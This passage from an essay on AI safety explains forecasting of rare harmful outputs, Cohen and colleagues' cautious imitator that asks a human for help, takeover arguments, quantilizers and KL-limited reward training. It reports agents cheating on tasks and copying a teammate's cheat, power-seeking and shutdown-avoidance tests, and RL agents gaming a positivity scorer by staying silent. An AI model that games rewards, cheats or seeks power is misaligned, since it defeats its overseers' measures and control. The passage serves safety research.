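| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% |

A developer who tried each of the 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly see no harm. But according to the forecast, a million prompts will probably include one that produces harm about once in every 15 tries.

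Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. Some forecasts were very far off, and the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of a factor of about 250. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and the simpler method underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

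The researchers also applied the forecasting method to behavior closer to the blackmail case. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice under any set of instructions was off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when no instructions in the test sample had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model's answers to such questions may also differ from what it does when it has real tools.

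A harmful answer can be likely across many prompts even if no single prompt is very risky. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts only up to a few hundred thousand prompts. The forecasts also assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so more testing of the same type does not help if the model is used differently. A developer who tested Vaid's agents one at a time would find that about 7% cheat. That would be a reasonable forecast for another million agents working alone, but far too low for agents that can read a teammate's accepted cheat.

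## An imitation learner with a proved limit on dangerous events

Tests can fail to predict how a system will behave in situations unlike the ones its developer tested. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues describe an imitator that recognizes such situations and leaves the decision to a person. They prove that events the demonstrator would almost never cause remain unlikely when the imitator acts instead. This is the best formal support for the idea that imitation limits harm.

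Earlier theory assumes that the world resets after each run. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption. Their imitator learns while it acts, and it cannot undo its early mistakes.

### How the imitator chooses

The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator. Each model is a complete policy and has a weight that reflects how plausible it is. At every step, the imitator does the following:

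1. It updates the weights according to how well each model predicted the demonstrator's past actions. It ignores its own past actions, which reveal nothing about the demonstrator.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps the leading ones. A model is kept if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the developer chooses.
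3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any leading model gives it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose an imitator answers complaints for a store manager. Its three leading models have weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, and one of them, model A, is correct.

| Response | Model A (50%) | Model B (30%) | Model C (20%) | Lowest |
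|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a refund | 70% | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| Refuse | 29.9% | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Threaten the customer | 0.1% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The lowest probabilities add up to 85%, so the imitator asks the manager 15% of the time. It never threatens anyone on its own. The manager makes a threat in 0.1% of the cases it receives, or 0.015% of all cases. An imitator that averaged the three models by weight would threaten customers about 3% of the time, roughly 30 times the manager's rate of 0.1%.

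The extra safety is temporary. As the manager answers more complaints, models B and C lose weight until the imitator stops using them. The imitator then copies model A exactly, so it makes a threat once in every 1,000 complaints.

Cohen and colleagues also simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. A client quits if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million candidate models. Over 20 runs of roughly 12,300 requests each, it asked the agent for help an average of 487 times per run, or on about 4% of requests. No client quit. This shows that the method can work on a small problem, but the researchers had made sure that one candidate model was exactly right.

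### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem needs three main assumptions:

- One of the candidate models is exactly correct.
- α is smaller than the correct model's initial weight, w. Cohen and colleagues suggest making it a few orders of magnitude smaller.
- The world and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. A customer who gets angrier on learning that a machine wrote the reply would violate this assumption.

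The chance that the correct model ever drops out of the leading group is then at most α/w. While it remains, the lowest probability for an action cannot be higher than the demonstrator's own. If the imitator asks for help with probability θ, the demonstrator then adds θ times their own probability of the action. In total,

imitator's probability of an action ≤ (1 + θ) × demonstrator's probability.

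Over a series of decisions, these factors multiply to at most e^S, where S is the sum of the values of θ. If S is 1, which corresponds to about one request for help, no course of events becomes more than 2.7 times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator. If S is 5, the limit is 148 times.

This guarantee limits rare harm much better than a total variation distance of 0.01, which allows the probability of a one-in-a-million event to rise to about 1%. When S is 1, the probability of the same event stays below three in a million plus the α/w chance that the correct model has dropped out. To extend the guarantee to one-in-a-million events, a developer therefore has to set α below a millionth of w. But a smaller α keeps more of the unlikely models in the leading group, so the imitator requests help more often.

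The main theorem has to limit S in advance, without knowing how often the imitator will ask. Cohen and colleagues first prove that the expected sum of θ³ is finite even if the imitator runs forever. It is at most

s = A × (24/w + 12) / α³,

where A is the number of available actions. Requests for help therefore become rarer, although they may never stop. Now take a dangerous event that the demonstrator would cause with probability p within t decisions. The proof shows that the imitator's probability P of causing it, with the correct model still in the leading group, satisfies

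P ≤ p × e^((t² × s / P)^(1/3)).

The highest P that this allows approaches zero as p does, so events that are unlikely enough under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator.

But "unlikely enough" is a very demanding condition. In a favorable case with two actions, w = 0.5 and α = 0.005, s is 960 million. For 1,000 decisions, the formula then gives a limit below 100% only if p is less than about 10^−43,000. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether better mathematics could improve it.

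The inequality for single decisions is more useful in practice, because the imitator calculates θ every time it acts. A developer could keep a running total and return control to the demonstrator when the total reaches 1. The total would rise quickly at first, so the imitator would need to watch the demonstrator for a while before taking over.

The assumption that one model is exactly correct is also hard to satisfy, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose none of the imitator's models of the store manager accounts for how the manager reacts to a bomb threat. If they all assign high probability to the same wrong response, the imitator will give that response without asking the manager.

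Even under ideal conditions, the theorem only compares the imitator with its demonstrator. It limits approximation errors, such as the excess crashes in the simulated roundabout, but it allows the imitator to crash as often as people do. A driver about to crash also doesn't have time to ask for help.

### Whether an imitator could take over the world

Cohen and Hutter also argue that an imitator of people would not cause human extinction, and this argument does not depend on the algorithm. They published it in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, along with answers to six opposing arguments. Most of these involve a planner that forms inside the imitator and pursues its own goal.

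In one version, the planner copies people perfectly during training so that training will not change it, then pursues its goal after release. Cohen and Hutter reply that during training, the planner's only useful choice is to pass on the output of the part of the network that predicts human behavior. A fixed connection could do that just as well, so training should replace the planner with something that improves the predictions. They don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

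The writer Gwern Branwen makes another argument, that an imitator of human text might conclude that it is the machine in a story about an AI takeover and continue the story. Cohen and Hutter reply that human authors can describe a takeover but don't know how to carry one out, so the text would not contain a plan that works. This reply is persuasive for world domination but much less so for smaller crimes, because a novelist can easily write a blackmail email that would work if someone sent it.

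The reply therefore relies on a limit to what people can do. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) supports this limit, finding no reason to believe that pure imitation would produce abilities beyond those of the people imitated. But it adds that a predictive model might exceed the abilities of everyone in its data if it predicted what more capable people would do in the future. The limit would then be what any conceivable person could do.

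In a 2024 online discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, Matthew Barnett agreed that imitators are probably safe. He rejected the paper's main reason for thinking so, on the grounds that nobody has ever been able to take control of humanity. Vasco Grilo replied that most people lose interest in taking risks for more wealth once they are rich. He added that people seek power partly to win praise, and that nobody would be left to give it after human extinction. Barnett agreed that most people would not want extinction, but said he would be surprised if fewer than 10% wanted $10 trillion without other people's broad consent.

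Geoffrey Miller objected that some people do want mass death, such as religious terrorists and radical environmentalists. Members of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo acted on such a wish in 1995, when they released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Grilo answered that extremists will not train the most powerful models, and that many people who call for a smaller population would never kill anyone.

Grilo's answer is reasonable for a model that imitates the average person. But a model trained on everyone's behavior also learns from extremists. If one person in ten million would kill everyone given the means, a billion runs that each imitate a random person would include about 100 imitations of such people. Our safety would then depend on whether those runs had the means to do so.

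An imitator may well have resources that no single person has had. If 1,000 copies each work 100 times as fast as a person, they do about 270 years of one person's work in a day. They may also have access to many companies' computers at once. Each step could be something a person might do, even though no person could achieve the combined result. Grilo expects power to spread gradually among many imitators that would keep each other in check. Barnett also thinks imitators are safe mainly because they will not be powerful enough, but doubts that developers can rely on this in the long run.

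Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is most convincing for an imitator with roughly the means of an ordinary person, and it does not cover lesser harms.

### Many decisions and identical copies

An imitator that does harm once in a million decisions, as people do, does it about 1,000 times in a billion. If it only makes decisions that people would otherwise have made, the total harm stays the same. The total rises if cheap software leads to more decisions. If the number of decisions grows a thousandfold, the imitator has to be 1,000 times as safe as people per decision to keep the total harm constant.

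Identical copies can also fail together. Many companies require two people to approve a large payment. If each approver misses one fraudulent payment in 100, and their mistakes are independent, both miss one in 10,000. If the company replaces them with two copies of the same imitator, any type of forged invoice that always gets past one copy will also get past the other. Two people can also miss the same forgery, but they are less likely to share every weakness.

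Sharpening makes this worse because, at a temperature near zero, an imitator always chooses the most likely action, so two copies that see the same invoice make the same decision. An exact copy that sampled each decision from the approvers' own probabilities, as the definition of a policy allows, would keep more of the protection of having two approvers.

The timing of failures also matters. Imagine a million copies, each with a one-in-a-million chance of deleting its user's files on a given day. If the failures are independent, about one user a day loses their files, and the chance of ten or more losses in a day is about one in nine million. If a shared trigger, such as a faulty software update, makes every copy delete its user's files on one day in a million, the long-run average is the same, but a million users lose their files at once. Those who keep backups on each other's computers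 lose the backups too.

### Choosing the best of several samples

Developers often want a system to do better than the people it imitates. A simple method is to have the imitator produce n answers and use a score, such as a predicted user rating, to select the best. The selected answer can be harmful only if at least one of the n answers is. If each answer is harmful with probability p, the chance of that is

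1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ n × p.

The highest-scoring of 100 answers can therefore be harmful at most 100 times as often as a single answer. A one-in-a-million harm could rise to one in 10,000, but only if harmful answers score higher than the others. If harmful answers always score lowest, the chosen answer is harmful only when all 100 are.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) has a similar limit. It ranks the actions people might take by expected score, then picks at random from the top fraction q, weighting each action by how often people take it. With q = 0.1, it chooses from the top 10%.

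Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, gives a short proof that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is among people. Multiplying each action's probability by its cost and adding up the results gives

expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the human actions.

This holds for any cost that is never negative, even if the developer doesn't know the cost. If people's choices cause an average of $1 of hidden damage, a 0.1-quantilizer causes an average of at most $10 and a 0.01-quantilizer at most $100. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), which announces Taylor's work, adds that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this type of limit on cost.

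The limit applies to a single choice, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If a 0.1-quantilizer makes ten choices in a row, a sequence of choices can become 10^10 times as likely as it is among people. If it instead chooses once among complete plans, the factor stays at 10, but the developer needs to know how often people follow each plan.

Carey tested approximate quantilizers, which imitated only the best-scoring human demonstrations, on three simulated tasks in which the stated reward differed from the real aim. In one, based on a pinball game, an agent could score highly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. The quantilizers did better on the real aim than agents trained purely for the stated reward in all three tasks. But they improved substantially on ordinary imitation only in a task with a hopping robot, when the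 quantilizer used the top 1% of demonstrations. In the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse than ordinary imitation.

Limited data may explain some of this. Carey had 380 recordings of pinball games, so the top 1% was about four games. The theoretical limit applies to a quantilizer that knows how often people take each action, whereas an imitator trained on four games will make many approximation errors.

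*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely safe, although nobody has inspected each apple. The paper also raises the question of where a trustworthy heap would come from. A developer who reduces q may see performance keep improving until the system suddenly fails. For example, if reckless overtaking saves the most time and makes up 1% of the choices of the drivers in the earlier example, it makes up 10% of a 0.1-quantilizer's choices and all of a 0.01-quantilizer's.

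### Reinforcement learning held close to an imitator

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also keeps a system close to an imitator, but it doesn't limit each act separately. Reverse KL is an average, so a rare act can become much more common with little effect on it. Raising an act's probability from one in a million to 1%, with everything else scaled down in proportion, gives a reverse KL of only 0.08 nats. The table compares the highest rates that different methods allow for an act if the score or reward strongly favors it.

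| Method | Highest rate of a one-in-a-million act |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.0001% |
| Best of 100 samples, or a 0.01-quantilizer | 0.01% |
| Reward training with a reverse KL of 0.08 nats | about 1% |
| Reward training with a reverse KL of 10 nats | about 76% |

These figures assume that the imitator is a perfect copy. In their later paper on reinforcement learning, Cohen and colleagues show that a careful but imperfect imitator gives a small probability to some acts the demonstrator would never do, because it cannot rule them all out, especially in new situations. Reward training can then make those acts common. The trained system may be close to the imitator even though its reverse KL from the demonstrator is infinite.

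The main theorem uses an idealized predictor that considers every computable explanation of the demonstrator's behavior. It gives more weight to simpler explanations, halving the weight for each extra bit of program length. For any ordinary model of the demonstrator, there is a variant that behaves identically until some event happens for the first time, then tries to maximize reward. The recordings fit both equally well because the event has never happened.

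If the variant's program is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the ordinary model's weight. Once the event happens, the system can switch to pursuing reward for a total penalty of about 14 nats, however long it continues. The 20 bits are an illustration, and the real difference in length depends on how simply a program can describe the event and the reward.

More recordings help surprisingly little, because they only rule out variants triggered by events already in the data, and simple new events keep happening. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unfamiliar road conditions despite enormous datasets. They also consider limiting total variation distance instead of KL and find that it would be worse, because even with a perfect copy of the demonstrator, only reward-maximizing actions would become more likely.

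Nobody can build the idealized predictor, so the researchers tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text. They trained agents to write a teacher's lines in a conversation while Mixtral wrote the student's, and gave them a higher reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Each agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty line from the teacher often led to an empty reply from the student, which the scoring program rated as neutral and gave half the maximum reward. The agents used much of their budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself predicted silence, so continuing used very little of the budget. Agents with a budget of 20 nats also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation.

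An agent with a budget of 10 nats can always produce a behavior that the original model would produce in about one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers stay silent even that often. If they are right, the agents' behavior moved further from that of humans than from that of Mixtral. Another language model compared the conversations and rated the original Mixtral above the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agents 89% of the time.

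The harm was mild, since a silent teacher is only rude. The experiment also didn't test the theorem's assumption that pursuing the highest reward is generally simple. But it does show that reward training can lead a model to adopt a simple, unhelpful pattern that a predictive model seldom produces by itself, and to repeat it with little added KL. Lengthening the conversation without increasing the total KL budget did not make silence less frequent. The researchers therefore advise developers to monitor the total KL for a whole conversation rather than the average per word.

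They propose replacing the ordinary predictor with the cautious imitator from the 2022 paper. As long as the correct model remains in the leading group, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, apart from the actions it leaves to the demonstrator. Any system that stays within a KL budget of the cautious imitator then also stays within that budget of the demonstrator, so it cannot do anything the demonstrator would never do.

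No one has yet found a practical way to build this for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to recommend that approach where a mistake could be catastrophic. The system would also sometimes have to stop and ask for help, and staying close to human behavior could keep it from reaching its full ability.

The solution also does not remove the failures an imitator inherits from people. The 76% in the table was calculated for a perfect copy, so a better imitator would not lower it. To lower it, a developer would need a much smaller budget, a separate limit on each dangerous act, or a reward that does not favor the harm.
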